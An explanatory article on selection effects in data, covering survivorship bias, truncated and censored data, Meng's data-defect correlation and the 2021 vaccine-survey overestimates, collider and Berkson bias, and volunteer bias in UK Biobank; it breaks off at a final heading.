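# Selection effects in data: how survival, existence and layered filters distort evidence

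## What is a selection effect?

A selection effect is a distortion in evidence that arises because the characteristics of a case affect whether it gets into the data. Researchers in many fields have their own names for the problem. Epidemiologists have the healthy worker effect, astronomers have Malmquist bias, and economists have adverse selection. In each of these, a filter makes some kinds of case more likely than others to enter the data.

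The oldest well-known example of a selection effect appears in the third book of Cicero's *On the Nature of the Gods*, written in the first century BC. Diagoras, whom the ancients called the atheist, was visiting Samothrace when a friend showed him pictures of people who had survived dangerous storms, as proof that the gods answer prayers. Diagoras replied, "I see those who were saved, but where are those painted who were shipwrecked?" The pictures were votive tablets that sailors put up in thanks after surviving, so those who had prayed and drowned were missing from the evidence.

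It is uncertain whether Diagoras ever said this. Diogenes Laertius, in *Vitae philosophorum* (translated 1925), credits the remark to Diogenes the Cynic and adds that others give it to Diagoras. Cicero follows the story with another, in which Diagoras was aboard a ship in a storm and the crew decided that they had caused it by taking him on. He pointed to other ships in the same distress and asked whether each of those carried a Diagoras too. The crew had reasoned from their own ship alone, although they could see the others. The Samothrace story is a harder case because nobody can point to the people who drowned.

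A made-up example shows how little the tablets prove. Suppose storms catch 1,000 sailors and 500 survive, of whom 400 prayed and 100 did not. At least three histories are consistent with these numbers.

| History | Prayed and drowned | Did not pray and drowned | Survival with prayer | Survival without prayer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prayer is useless | 400 | 100 | 50% | 50% |
| Prayer helps | 100 | 400 | 80% | 20% |
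| Prayer harms | 500 | 0 | 44% | 100% |

The temple wall, with up to 400 pictures on it, and the harbour look the same in all three histories. An investigator who interviewed every living sailor, including the ungrateful ones, still could not tell the histories apart, because they differ only in whether the drowned sailors had prayed.

### Target population, sample and inclusion

The target population is everything a conclusion is meant to be about, whether or not anyone recorded it. *Exploring the impact of selection bias in observational studies of COVID-19* defines it similarly, as "the group that inferences are to be made about". For the friend at Samothrace, it was everyone who prayed in a storm, including those who died. The sample is the part of the target population that ends up in the data.

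Statisticians mark the difference with an inclusion variable, S, which is 1 for a case that enters the data and 0 for a case that does not. Qiu, Kovačević and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Holistic Understanding of Selection Bias for Causal Effect Identification*, use it to define selection bias. Write V for everything of interest about a case, such as a patient's history, treatment and outcome. Selection bias is then preferential inclusion such that

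P(V | S = 1) ≠ P(V),

which means that the included cases have a different distribution from the population as a whole. The condition for safety is the mirror image. As *Sample Selection Bias in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2024) puts it, if S is independent of a patient's features and outcome, the study population represents the target population. A lottery satisfies that condition. A sign-up sheet rarely does.

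Bayes' rule gives the exact form of the distortion:

P(v | S = 1) = P(v) × P(S = 1 | v) / P(S = 1).

The share of a sample made up by one kind of case equals that kind's share of the population, multiplied by the ratio of its chance of inclusion to the average chance. If 10% of people answer a survey but 30% of graduates do, graduates' share of the responses will be three times their share of the population. A kind of case with no chance of inclusion will be missing from the sample, however common it is in the population.

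Whether a sample is faulty depends on the question. Qiu and colleagues imagine a government that uses a long, voluntary, online survey to estimate how much a free community fitness centre would improve heart health across the country. The people who answer are mostly well off and well educated. Many of them already exercise, so the centre would do little for them, and the survey badly understates what it would do for poorer people who have nowhere to exercise. The same data might be perfectly adequate for a question about the people who answered. Qiu and colleagues contrast this with a cancer drug, whose makers want to know how it works in people with cancer, so the absence of healthy people from their data is not a defect. *A novel framework for classification of selection processes in epidemiological research* (Björk, Nilsson and colleagues, 2020) likewise argues that a long-running health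 study that measures many things at once can be declared free of selection effects only for a particular question.

### Why this is not ordinary sampling error

Even a perfectly random sample can differ from the population by chance. If half of a country supports some measure, a random sample of 100 people will typically be off by about five percentage points. With 10,000 people the typical error is half a point, and with a million it is a twentieth of a point. Random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so anyone who can pay for a large enough sample can make it as small as they like.

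Now suppose that supporters of the measure are keener to answer, so that 60% of the people willing to respond are supporters. A sample of 100 gives a figure near 60%, give or take five points, and a cautious reader might still allow for an even split. A sample of a million gives 60%, give or take a twentieth of a point, and the same reader would now rule out the true figure with great confidence. The extra data has made the estimate more precise, but it is a precise estimate for the wrong group of people. (How far off it is depends on how closely support and willingness to answer go together.)

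### Filters that act before anyone collects data

The fitness survey shows sampling bias in the ordinary sense, because the investigators reached the wrong people. The right people existed and were at home, so a better design, such as door-to-door interviews, could have reached them.

Other filters act before a study begins, so recruiting more people does not remove them. Björk and colleagues distinguish selection caused by a study from selection that occurs in the population whether or not anyone studies it. They say that selection in the population tends to persist even in "perfect" studies that use registers of everyone in a country. For example, a national register of every live birth may still understate how often malformations arise, because a malformation often raises the risk of miscarriage, and many miscarriages go unobserved. They argue that some researchers believe complete recruitment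 and follow-up rule out selection problems because most definitions in epidemiology cover only selection caused by the study.

Such filters work in several ways:

- **Destruction.** Much of what archaeologists know about prehistoric people comes from caves. If the same people also painted trees, hides and hillsides, the weather removed the paint long ago. (The more famous example is the bullet holes in aircraft that made it home.)
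- **Self-sorting.** If smokers who develop a bad cough early on are likelier to quit, then the people who still smoke years later have coughed less than the quitters did, and smoking looks gentler than it is.
- **Detection limits.** A telescope with limited sensitivity picks up dim stars nearby but only brilliant ones far away, so the distant stars in its catalogue are brighter by nature than the near ones. This is Malmquist bias.
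- **Definitions.** The standard US unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work. Take a labour force of 100 with ten people unemployed. If five of the ten give up looking, the rate falls from 10% to about 5%, and nobody has found a job.
- **Non-existence.** Only people who have a disease can show how fast it progresses. For everyone else there is no rate of progression to record, so a study of progression is always a study of those who fell ill.

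Björk and colleagues define selection more broadly than this list does. They include any process that splits a population non-randomly, such as a doctor's decision to give one treatment to the sicker patients and another to the rest. Most researchers would call that confounding, meaning that a third factor (here, severity) influences both the treatment and the outcome. The distinction is worth keeping because a selection effect, as Qiu and colleagues use the term, leaves some cases absent or under-represented, whereas the doctor's data may include every patient and still mislead because the groups being compared are unlike.

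Some authors reserve "sampling bias" for samples that do not generalise and "selection bias" for false comparisons within a sample, but many others use the two terms interchangeably. Readers should therefore check which meaning applies in a given paper.

### Missing cases that leave a trace, and missing cases that do not

Suppose that the harbour master at Samothrace had kept a list of everyone who sailed. An investigator would then know that 500 sailors were missing, though not which of them had prayed. If all 500 had, then 400 of 900 praying sailors survived, or 44%. If none had, then all 400 sailors who prayed survived. The survival rate with prayer must therefore lie between 44% and 100%. Without the list, the investigator could not set a lower limit, because the number of sailors who prayed and drowned might be 500 or 50,000.

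Statisticians call data truncated when they contain no trace of the excluded cases, not even their number, and censored when the analyst knows how many cases are hidden. *Efficient Statistics, in High Dimensions, from Truncated Samples* (2018) draws the same distinction, based on whether the analyst knows the proportion of hidden cases. *Computationally and Statistically Efficient Truncated Regression* (2020) gives an example of each. Data from a clinical study of obesity are truncated because the study includes nobody below its weight threshold and doesn't record how many such people there are. An insurer's data are censored when its policies pay out up to a limit, because it sees the exact size of every loss below the limit but only the number of losses above it.

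Some surveys have a record of who did not respond, and others do not. A polling firm that draws a list of addresses knows which households did not answer. A poll that anyone may fill in online has no such list, so its organisers cannot tell how many people saw it but did not respond. *Consistent Empirical Bayes Estimation of the Mean of a Mixing Distribution* (2025) covers both forms of non-response. It also names some classic problems in which the missing cases leave no record, such as estimating how many species biologists have yet to see, or how many words Shakespeare knew, including those he never wrote down.

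One medical dataset can contain both. *Penalized regression for left-truncated and right-censored survival data* describes a hypothetical group of patients who become eligible for a study only when they reach a milestone after diagnosis, such as a genomic test. A patient who enters the study and later drops out of follow-up is a censored case, because the researchers know that this person lived at least until the last contact. A patient who dies between the diagnosis and the test never enters, and the study has no record of them. An analyst who treats the study as a list of everyone diagnosed, and counts survival from diagnosis, will overestimate how long people with the disease live.

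*Efficient Statistics, in High Dimensions, from Truncated Samples* traces work on truncated data back at least to Daniel Bernoulli, who in 1760 used methods of this sort to argue for immunisation against smallpox. In 1897 Francis Galton tried to estimate the average and spread of speeds for American trotting horses in general from a truncated record, the speeds of registered trotters. He assumed that running times follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, before the register cuts part of it off. Under that assumption, one can infer the rest of the curve from the shape of the visible part. But if the assumption is wrong, no one can detect the error from the registered horses alone, because many different populations of slower horses would have produced the same register.

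### Sorting selection effects by mechanism

Many fields have named their own selection biases, so a newcomer has a long list to memorise. One informal classification tries to shorten it by grouping the biases into six classes according to what the filter does, regardless of where it operates.

An *instrument* may have a threshold, as a telescope does. The classification also puts scientific journals here, because a journal that prints only statistically significant results works like a detector that cannot register anything weaker. A *category* may exclude cases by definition, as "unemployed" excludes jobless people who have stopped looking for work. *Attrition* removes cases over time, so a history of the internet based on what is still online leaves out deleted posts and closed platforms. In *self-sorting*, the cases decide whether to be included, so health insurance at a single flat price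 attracts people who expect to be ill. *Existence* covers observations that require the observer to be in a certain position or to exist at all; nobody could measure physical constants in a universe that ruled out life. In *feedback*, earlier selections tighten later ones. A video site shows more of what a viewer clicked on, the viewer clicks again, and everything else gradually disappears from view.

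The classes in this scheme overlap. Attrition and self-sorting differ in who was in control, which is often unclear. When pupils leave a charter school during a study of it, for example, they may have chosen to go or the school may have pushed them out. Feedback is less a class of its own than something that can happen to any of the others over time. The existence class also seems loose, because it includes the good health of people in work, which would fit just as well under self-sorting (the sick do not apply) or attrition (the sick leave).

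Björk and colleagues avoid some of this by classifying each process in three separate ways instead of using a single list: whether it acts in the population or only in the study, whether it changes who is exposed to something or who is in the population at all, and when it acts relative to the exposure and the outcome. This suits epidemiology, where studies have exposures and outcomes, but it is awkward to apply to telescopes and temple walls. The six classes are cruder but apply to more fields, and they work best as a set of places to look. They can help an investigator notice that pupils are missing from the charter school's data, even if it is unclear whether those pupils chose to leave.

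## How large is the error, and why does more data not remove it?

When supporters of a measure were more willing to answer a poll, the result stayed near 60% however many people took part. A short derivation gives the exact size of such an error in terms of two variables defined for each member of the target population: a value X, such as income or vaccination status, and the inclusion variable S.

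### The covariance identity

Write E[X] for the average of X over the whole target population. Since S is 1 for included cases and 0 for the rest, E[S] is the fraction of the population that gets in, P(S = 1). Multiplying X by S keeps the included values and turns all the others into zeros, so the average among included cases is E[XS] / E[S]. The selection gap is that average minus the population average:

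gap = E[XS] / E[S] − E[X] = (E[XS] − E[X] × E[S]) / E[S].

The top of the last fraction is the definition of the covariance between X and S, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Therefore

selection gap = Cov(X, S) / P(S = 1).

The error in the average is the covariance between the trait and inclusion in the data, meaning how much the two vary together, divided by the share of the population included. If cases with high values are included more often, the covariance is positive and the data overstate the average, while including them less often makes the data understate it.

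The derivation doesn't assume a bell curve, a large sample or any randomness. Pan and Pan (2026) give it in one line in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* and note that it needs no independence assumption. The result holds even if each person would either always answer a survey or never answer it. It also covers yes-or-no traits, because if X is 1 for people with the trait and 0 for everyone else, the average of X is the share who have it.

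Suppose half of a population of one million has some trait. People with the trait enter the data with probability 0.12 and the others with probability 0.08. The data then contain 60,000 people with the trait and 40,000 without it, so the trait's share in the data is 60%, ten percentage points above the true 50%. The identity gives the same gap. The fraction included is 0.10, the average of XS is 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.06, and the covariance is 0.06 − 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.01. Dividing the covariance by the fraction included gives 0.01 / 0.10 = 0.10.

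### Quality, quantity and difficulty

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng rewrote the identity to separate the quality of a dataset from its size. A correlation is a covariance divided by the standard deviations (the typical spreads) of the two quantities, which puts it on a scale from −1 to 1. If f is the fraction included, the standard deviation of S is √(f(1 − f)). Replacing the covariance with the correlation times the two standard deviations, and dividing by f, gives the form in Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*:

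gap = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ.

Here ρ is the correlation between X and S, and σ is the standard deviation of X. Meng calls the three factors data quality, data quantity and problem difficulty, and calls ρ the "data defect correlation". In the example, σ is 0.5 and the standard deviation of S is 0.3, so ρ is 0.01 / 0.15, or about 0.067. The quantity factor is √(0.9 / 0.1) = 3, and 0.067 × 3 × 0.5 is again about ten percentage points.

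A correlation of 0.067 is large compared with what random sampling would produce, though it would be negligible in many kinds of research. Even a simple random sample has a slightly non-zero ρ by chance, typically about 1 / √N, where N is the size of the population. For a million people, that is 0.001. The example's correlation is 67 times as large, so its error is 67 times the typical error of a simple random sample of 100,000.

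From this Meng derives a "Law of Large Populations": for a given nonzero average ρ, the error relative to that of a random sample of the same size grows with √N. If response habits are the same, the absolute error is the same in a large population as in a small one. With inclusion rates of 12% and 8%, the gap is ten points in a town or a continent. The relative error is larger for the continent because a tenth of its population is a very large sample, and a random sample of that size would have almost no error.

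### How many random draws is a dataset worth?

Meng's effective sample size is the number of simple random draws that would have the same mean squared error (the average of the squared error) as the dataset in hand. Unless that number is a sizeable share of the population, it is approximately

n_eff = (f / (1 − f)) × (1 / ρ²).

In the example this is (0.1 / 0.9) × 225 = 25, so the 100,000 responses are worth about 25 random draws. As a check, when the true percentage is 50%, the standard error from 25 random draws is 0.5 / √25 = 0.1, or ten percentage points.

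Suppose the organisers double both inclusion rates, to 24% and 16%. They now have 200,000 responses, but the estimate is still 60% and still only as accurate as one from 25 random draws. If they continue until they have recruited everyone with the trait and two-thirds of the others, the data cover 83% of the population and the estimate is still 60%. The quantity factor has shrunk, but ρ has grown enough to cancel this out, from 0.067 to 0.45. Extra responses start to reduce the error only after that, when the only people left to recruit are those without the trait.

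Covering nearly everyone does solve the problem. If the data include 99% of this population, the figure can't exceed 50.5%, even if every missing person lacks the trait. The blog post *Unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) suggests that people trust large datasets because a 99% sample is almost exactly right, so samples close to that seem likely to be nearly right too. But as the example shows, a sample covering 83% of the population may be no more accurate than one covering 10%.

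For a trait that about half the population has, Meng approximates the effective sample size as 4 × (f / Δ)², where f is the fraction of the population sampled and Δ is the difference in inclusion rates between people with and without the trait. He applied this to the 2016 US presidential election, guessing that all the late polls together had reached about 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. Data from the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large online survey, suggested that ρ, the correlation between supporting Donald Trump and responding, was about −0.005. This corresponds to a response rate a tenth of a percentage point lower among Trump's supporters than among other people. The effective sample size was therefore about 400, which gives a margin of error of five points, compared with 0.06 points if all 2.3 million responses are treated as a random sample.

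Meng anticipates the objection that a gap of a tenth of a percentage point is not small when the response rate is only 1%. The objection is fair, since response rates of roughly 0.95% and 1.05% would make an evenly divided electorate look like 47.5% against 52.5%. It also helps explain why a tiny correlation produces such a large error, which is partly that ρ cannot be large when few people are included. With 1% included and an even split, its maximum is about 0.1.

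A large dataset can still be more accurate than a small survey. Meng's work began with the question of whether to trust a 1% survey with a 60% response rate or administrative records that cover 80% of the population. The records' quantity factor is about 26 times smaller than the survey's, so the records are more accurate unless their ρ is more than 26 times as large. Meng judged that they probably would be more accurate. At 50% coverage the ratio falls to 13, and he was no longer confident that they would be.

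### The vaccine surveys of 2021

Researchers can seldom calculate ρ, because they would need to know the true population average. COVID-19 vaccination in the United States was an exception, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collected counts of the doses that states administered. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (*Nature*, 2021), by Bradley, Kuriwaki, Meng and colleagues, compared those counts with three online surveys of adults between January and May of that year.

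| Survey | Responses | How it recruited people | Overestimate of first doses, mid-May | Range if the CDC count was off by up to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | about 250,000 a week | Invitations to active Facebook users | 17 points | 14–20 |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 a wave | Texts and emails to households with known contact details | 14 points | 11–17 |
| Axios–Ipsos | about 1,000 a wave | A standing panel recruited by post, with tablets for people who were offline | 4.2 points | 1–7 |

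In April 2021 the Delphi–Facebook survey of 250,000 people had an effective sample size of less than 10, a loss of 99.99%. The Census Bureau's survey had lost over 99% by May. Ten random draws from an evenly split population have a standard error of about 16 points, and the Facebook survey was off by about that much.

Part of the cause was education. People without a college degree were less likely to have had the vaccine, and the Facebook sample had nearly 20 points too few of them. Its organisers adjusted for age and gender but not for education or race. That cannot be the whole explanation, as Bradley and colleagues note, because the Census Bureau did adjust for both and was still more than ten points too high in late May. (Reweighting can shrink ρ, but only for differences that the analyst has measured.)

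The narrow error margins made these errors more dangerous. A conventional 95% confidence interval reflects only random sampling error. For 250,000 responses, it is about a quarter of a point either way, even after allowing for the survey's weights, so a reader who trusted it would have ruled out the true figure. The Axios–Ipsos estimates were also somewhat high, but their intervals were about three points either way and contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves. Meng calculates that a 95% interval still covers the truth at least half the time if the bias is under two standard errors, but practically never once the bias exceeds five. A larger survey has a smaller standard error, so the same bias amounts to more standard errors and the interval is more likely to miss the truth.

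Many survey reports print an effective sample size, usually based on an older definition by the statistician Leslie Kish. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues, 2026) explains that Kish's measure counts the precision lost to uneven weights but leaves out selection bias. By that definition, the Facebook survey's weekly sample still had an effective size of roughly 170,000.

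Similar errors turned up elsewhere. In India, *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared two surveys with the government's vaccination records. The survey with a median of 25,000 responses overestimated uptake by 37 percentage points on average, while the one with 2,700 was 14 points too high. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* examined 34 surveys of people aged 18 to 59 and found that 29 differed significantly from the benchmark, 24 of them on the high side. However, seven of the eight earliest surveys were too low, so the error did not always go in the same direction.

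### The reply from the Facebook survey's designers

Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) responded to an earlier version of the vaccine paper in *Big data, big problems*. They had helped design and run the Facebook survey and agreed that it overestimated vaccination. Their main objection was that the effective sample size applies only to estimating a population average, while their survey was built to detect sudden local rises in symptoms and follow trends.

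An error that is the same everywhere does not affect a comparison. If every state's figure is 15 points too high, the states are still in the right order. Reinhart and Tibshirani therefore asked how large a random sample would be needed to rank the states by vaccination rate as well as their survey did. For 27 March 2021, one of the survey's worst dates, it would have taken nearly 4,000 people. By the summer it would have taken 15,000 to 20,000. Ranking was hard in March because the states' true rates were close together, and even a random sample of 20,000 would have produced only a mediocre ranking.

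The Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021) included a warning that officials who relied on the big surveys might spend billions of dollars on the wrong communities. But deciding which communities to help is closer to ranking than to estimating a national average, and for ranking the survey was worth thousands of draws rather than ten. Still, 4,000 out of 250,000 is a loss of 98%. Bradley and colleagues also point out that the survey's organisers published estimates of national uptake themselves, whatever they had built it for.

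Reinhart and Tibshirani also showed that ρ can rise while nobody's willingness to respond changes. In their model, half the population is sceptical of vaccines. Sceptics are a quarter as likely as the others to answer the survey, and half as likely to be vaccinated at any given time. When 20% of non-sceptics are vaccinated, the true rate is 15% and the survey estimate is 18%. When 80% are vaccinated, the true rate is 60% and the estimate is 72%. The gap grows from 3 points to 12, although each group is as likely to respond as before. A rising ρ is therefore poor evidence that a survey's recruitment is getting worse.

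The identity requires only that the recorded values are true, and their last objection is that they may not be. They imagine an interviewer so intimidating that everyone in a perfectly random sample claims to have had the vaccine. Anyone who worked backwards from the error would find a large ρ even though there was no selection. The surveys also worded their questions differently. Axios–Ipsos asked whether people knew anyone who had received the vaccine and let them include themselves, which may have made it easier to admit to not having had it. Some of the 17 points could therefore come from false answers, and the comparison with the CDC cannot separate those from selection.

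### When is the gap zero?

The gap is zero exactly when the covariance is zero. That happens if everyone is included or if everyone has the same value of X. It also happens, apart from chance variation, if inclusion is unrelated to X, as in a lottery.

A zero gap may also come about by cancellation, and then it holds for one question only. Suppose that a third of a population opposes a policy, a third is neutral and a third supports it, scored −1, 0 and 1. If 30% of people on each side respond but only 10% of the neutral ones do, the average score in the data is 0, which is correct. But the share of neutral people appears to be 14% when it is really 33%. (Gaps at different levels of selection can cancel in the same way.)

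We cannot tell from the included cases whether the covariance between X and S is zero, because S = 1 for all of them. Meng argues that no cleverer method can solve this problem. If we could calculate ρ from the sample alone, the identity would give us the error, and we could subtract it to recover the truth about people on whom we had no information.

As with the sailors at Samothrace, very different populations fit the same data. The 60,000 people with the trait and 40,000 without it could equally have come from a population in which 60% have the trait and everyone responds at the same rate. Even an analyst who knows that the population is a million can say only that the true share is between 6% and 96%.

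Narrowing that range requires information from outside the sample or an assumption about how people entered it. Election results provide such information, but only after the poll. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) used results from the 2024 US presidential election to calculate ρ for a large national poll. No correlation was larger than about 0.01 in either direction, yet the effective sample sizes in the biggest states were more than 99% below the actual ones. Meng had proposed using the correlations from one election as a guide to the likely error in the next, which works only if the same people keep avoiding pollsters for much the same reasons.

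## How can selection create or hide a relationship?

So far the error has been in a single average, such as the share of people who are vaccinated. Selection can also distort the relationship between two variables. It can make unrelated variables correlate in the data, and it can weaken or even reverse a real relationship.

### Colliders

Causal diagrams make it easier to see when selection will create or hide a relationship. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from one point to another means the first variable directly affects the second. *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias* (Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins, 2004) uses the example of smoking, which has one arrow to carrying matches and another to lung cancer. People who carry matches get lung cancer more often, but taking away their matches would not protect them. The association comes from a common cause, smoking, and disappears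 if researchers compare smokers only with smokers.

A collider is a variable with two or more causes. Holding it fixed usually creates an association between those causes, whereas holding a common cause fixed removes one. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a prestigious school, where academic and sporting ability may both help a child get in. Even if the two abilities are almost unrelated among children in general, they can be strongly related among the school's pupils, because a pupil who is hopeless at sport probably got in on academic merit.

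Analysts can cause the same trouble without leaving anyone out of the sample, by adjusting for a collider in their statistical model. (Keeping only the questions that an AI model answered correctly can also do it.)

### Berkson's paradox

The classic case comes from Berkson (1946), in *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data*. Suppose that 10% of people have one disease and 10% have another, and that neither disease makes the other more likely. A hospital admits everyone who has either disease and nobody else. In a town of 10,000 people, the numbers are:

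| Group | Has the second disease | Does not have it | Share with the second disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town, with the first disease | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Town, without the first disease | 900 | 8,100 | 10% |
| Patients with the first disease | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Patients without the first disease | 900 | 0 | 100% |

Every patient without the first disease has the second, while only 10% of patients with the first also have the second. The correlation between the diseases is zero in the town and −0.9 in the hospital. A doctor who saw only patients might conclude that each disease protects against the other, but the negative correlation appears only because the hospital sample excludes 8,100 healthy people.

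The covariance identity gives the same answer when applied to each group separately. Everyone with the first disease gets in, so S does not vary among them and the selection gap is zero. Among people without it, only the 10% with the second disease get in. The covariance is 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.09, and dividing by the fraction included gives a gap of 0.09 / 0.1 = 0.9, which raises the second disease's share from 10% to 100%. A comparison between two groups is distorted whenever the gap differs between them.

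Real hospitals are less strict, and the false association can go either way. Suppose the hospital admits 1% of people with neither disease and 5% of people with exactly one. If it admits 10% of those with both, then 18% of patients with the first disease have the second, compared with 36% of patients without the first, so the diseases still appear to be negatively related. If it admits 50% of those with both, the figures are 53% and 36%, and the diseases appear to be positively related. If it admits 25%, there is no association, because each disease multiplies the chance of admission by five whether or not the patient has the other. Griffith and colleagues state the general rule that two independent causes of selection stay unassociated in the sample only if their effects multiply exactly.

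*Observations by a statistical watchdog* recalls a dispute from the late 1950s over Professor Henschen's claim, based on autopsy data, that arteriosclerosis and cancer were negatively correlated. The memoir's author and a physician, Willem van der Linden, used a simple numerical example to show that different death risks could produce this pattern even if the diseases were unrelated among the living. Everyone in the autopsy data has died of something, so a person who did not have cancer is more likely to have had another fatal disease.

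Selection can also distort randomised trials. Hernán and colleagues imagine a trial of an HIV drug that has no effect on whether patients develop AIDS. Side effects make some treated patients drop out, and patients with badly damaged immune systems also tend to drop out. A treated patient who stays despite the side effects is therefore less likely to have a badly damaged immune system, so the drug looks protective among those who remain. Randomisation doesn't prevent this, because it only makes the groups alike at the start, before patients drop out.

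### Narrow ranges and the rule for regression

Selection can also hide a real relationship. Price (2026), in *Bell Correlations and Selection Bias*, imagines two rare diseases of mice, both due to abnormalities in the genes for white hair. A few white mice get them and grey mice never do, so the diseases are correlated across mice in general. A laboratory that breeds only white mice will miss the correlation because it has held the common cause fixed.

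This is called range restriction because the sample covers only part of the range of some variable, often one of the two under study. Suppose each hour of revision adds ten marks to a pupil's exam result, and luck adds or subtracts ten. There are eight pupils, one lucky and one unlucky at each level of revision.

| Hours of revision | Marks | Average mark, all pupils | Average mark, pupils who scored 60 or more |
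|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40, 60 | 50 | 60 |
| 2 | 50, 70 | 60 | 70 |
| 3 | 60, 80 | 70 | 70 |
| 4 | 70, 90 | 80 | 80 |

Across all eight pupils, the correlation between hours of revision and marks is 0.75. Among the four who revised for three or four hours, it is only 0.45, because revision varies less in this group while luck varies as much as before. But pupils who revised for four hours still scored ten marks more on average than those who revised for three. A regression estimates this slope, the change in the outcome for each extra unit of the predictor, and it gives ten marks per hour in both the full and restricted samples.

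Selection on the predictor alone weakens the correlation but doesn't change the slope, as long as the model is correctly specified, which here means the relationship really is a straight line. If revision stopped helping after three hours, a study of pupils who all revised for longer than that would find a slope of zero, which would be badly wrong for everyone else. The rule also fails if lucky pupils are more likely to take part, because selection then no longer depends only on the predictor.

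The rule helps explain why an unrepresentative sample can still answer a causal question. *Non-random selection with and without bias due to selecting on an exposure* argues that epidemiologists have paid too little attention to cases where selection does not cause bias. IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, points to Hill and Doll's 1956 study of smoking and lung cancer among British doctors. Doctors are not a random sample of the public, but the study still helped establish the link.

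Selecting on the outcome is more dangerous. Suppose a study includes only pupils who scored at least 60. It leaves out two pupils who revised little and had bad luck, so the remaining pupils who revised little were all lucky. The average scores for one and two hours of revision rise by ten marks, those for three and four hours do not change, and the fitted slope falls from 10 to about 6. The study would therefore underestimate the value of revision by about 40%.

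Odds ratios are an important exception. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 smokers and 10 of 1,000 non-smokers have a disease, and that a study includes all the ill people but only a tenth of the healthy people in each group. The risks in the study are 17% and 9%, while the true risks are 2% and 1%. But the odds ratio, which compares the number of ill people per healthy person in the two groups, is still 2.02, because the study leaves out the same fraction of healthy people from each group. Mathur and Shpitser (2024) note in *Simple graphical rules for assessing selection bias* that certain kinds of selection on the outcome can leave odds ratios unchanged.

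The exception no longer holds if the exposure also affects which healthy people enter the study. Hernán and colleagues describe a study of oestrogen and heart attacks whose comparison group includes too many women with hip fractures. Oestrogen protects against such fractures, so the comparison group contains unusually few women who take it. Oestrogen will then appear to raise the risk of heart attacks even if it has no effect on them.

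### Who got tested for COVID-19?

Griffith and colleagues consider a simplified version of British COVID-19 testing up to late April 2020, in which only frontline health workers and people ill enough to need hospital care were tested. The health workers in such data include many mild cases, while everyone else is severely ill. Working in health care therefore appears to protect against severe disease, even if heavier exposure to the virus makes health workers sicker.

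Griffith and colleagues then examined real COVID-19 testing records from UK Biobank, a long-running health study of about half a million British volunteers. Of 486,967 participants, 1,410 (about 0.3%) had data on testing. Of the 2,556 characteristics they checked, 811 (32%) were associated with having had a test, including frailty, medication, air pollution, blood pressure and genetic ancestry. Infection also affects who gets tested, so each of the 811 could appear to be related to infection among the tested participants solely because of how they were selected. This doesn't prove that any particular finding about COVID-19 was wrong.

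The results for ACE inhibitors, a common type of blood pressure drug, varied with the sample. Among users of a British symptom-tracking app, people taking these drugs were twice as likely to report symptoms that suggested COVID-19, and in an earlier, smaller set of the data the odds ratio was above four. Among users who had been tested, the direction reversed, though the evidence for any association was weak. Griffith and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that selection differed between these groups. People on blood pressure drugs may have worried more about the virus and so been keener to use the app, and people with symptoms may have been more likely to remember to fill it in.

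Some early reports even suggested that smoking protected people from infection. To see whether selection could produce such a result by itself, Griffith and colleagues assumed that smoking had no effect and that smokers made up 27% of the population but only 5% of the sample. They varied how strongly infection affected inclusion and how it interacted with smoking. In 40% of the combinations they tried, selection alone made the odds of infection among smokers at least twice as high, or at most half as high, as among non-smokers. (That is a share of the settings on their grid, so it cannot be read as a 40% chance that the reports were wrong.)

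False associations of this kind can still be useful for prediction. A model that predicts test results in London may work well in the North East of England if the same things determine who gets tested in both places. It would do worse on untested people.

### The volunteers of UK Biobank

UK Biobank's half a million participants were already a selected group before the pandemic. The study invited 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69 between 2006 and 2010, and 5.5% took part. Van Alten, Domingue and colleagues (2024), in *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering*, compared the participants with people of the same ages and areas in the 2011 census, which had a response rate of 95%. They tested 21 associations between variables such as age, work and health, and all 21 differed between the volunteers and the census group.

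| Comparison | Census | UK Biobank |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of paid work, people in poor health compared with others | 50 points lower | 30 points lower |
| Rate of poor health, people born before 1950 compared with younger people | 5 points higher | 0.5 points lower |
| Share born before 1950, women compared with men | 1 point higher | 2.5 points lower |

In the second row, older people appear slightly healthier. This is probably because older people in poor health tended to stay at home, so those who came were unusually fit for their age. Only 4.4% of participants reported poor health, compared with 9.3% in the census sample, even though the participants were about three and a half years older on average.

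If health alone had determined who took part, the difference in paid work in the first row would still be 50 points under the regression rule, because health is the predictor. The difference was only 30, so something connected with employment must also have affected who volunteered.

Whether this matters for medical research is less settled. Earlier comparisons found that volunteering had little effect on estimates of risk factors for death. van Alten and colleagues reply that those comparisons relied on health surveys with an average response rate of 68%, which may also have been skewed by who chose to take part. They recalculated the risks, giving more weight to the kinds of people who were under-represented in UK Biobank. The risks linked to most lifestyle factors changed little, as in the earlier work, but the risk linked to physical inactivity rose a lot. Before weighting, people who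 did no physical activity had a death rate 34% higher than people who did more than seven and a half hours a week. After weighting, their death rate was about twice that of the more active group.

Genetic studies have the same problem. *Participation bias in the UK Biobank distorts genetic associations and downstream analyses* applied weights to 19 traits and found that they mostly changed the size of genetic effects, not their direction. *Correcting for volunteer bias in GWAS increases SNP effect sizes* describes a stranger result, in which a person's sex appears to be partly heritable through chromosomes other than X and Y. No known biological mechanism could cause this, and it does not appear in datasets that people join more passively. It could arise if some genetic variants affect men's willingness to volunteer differently from women's, because those variants would then be more common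 in one sex among the volunteers.

### Is all selection bias collider bias?

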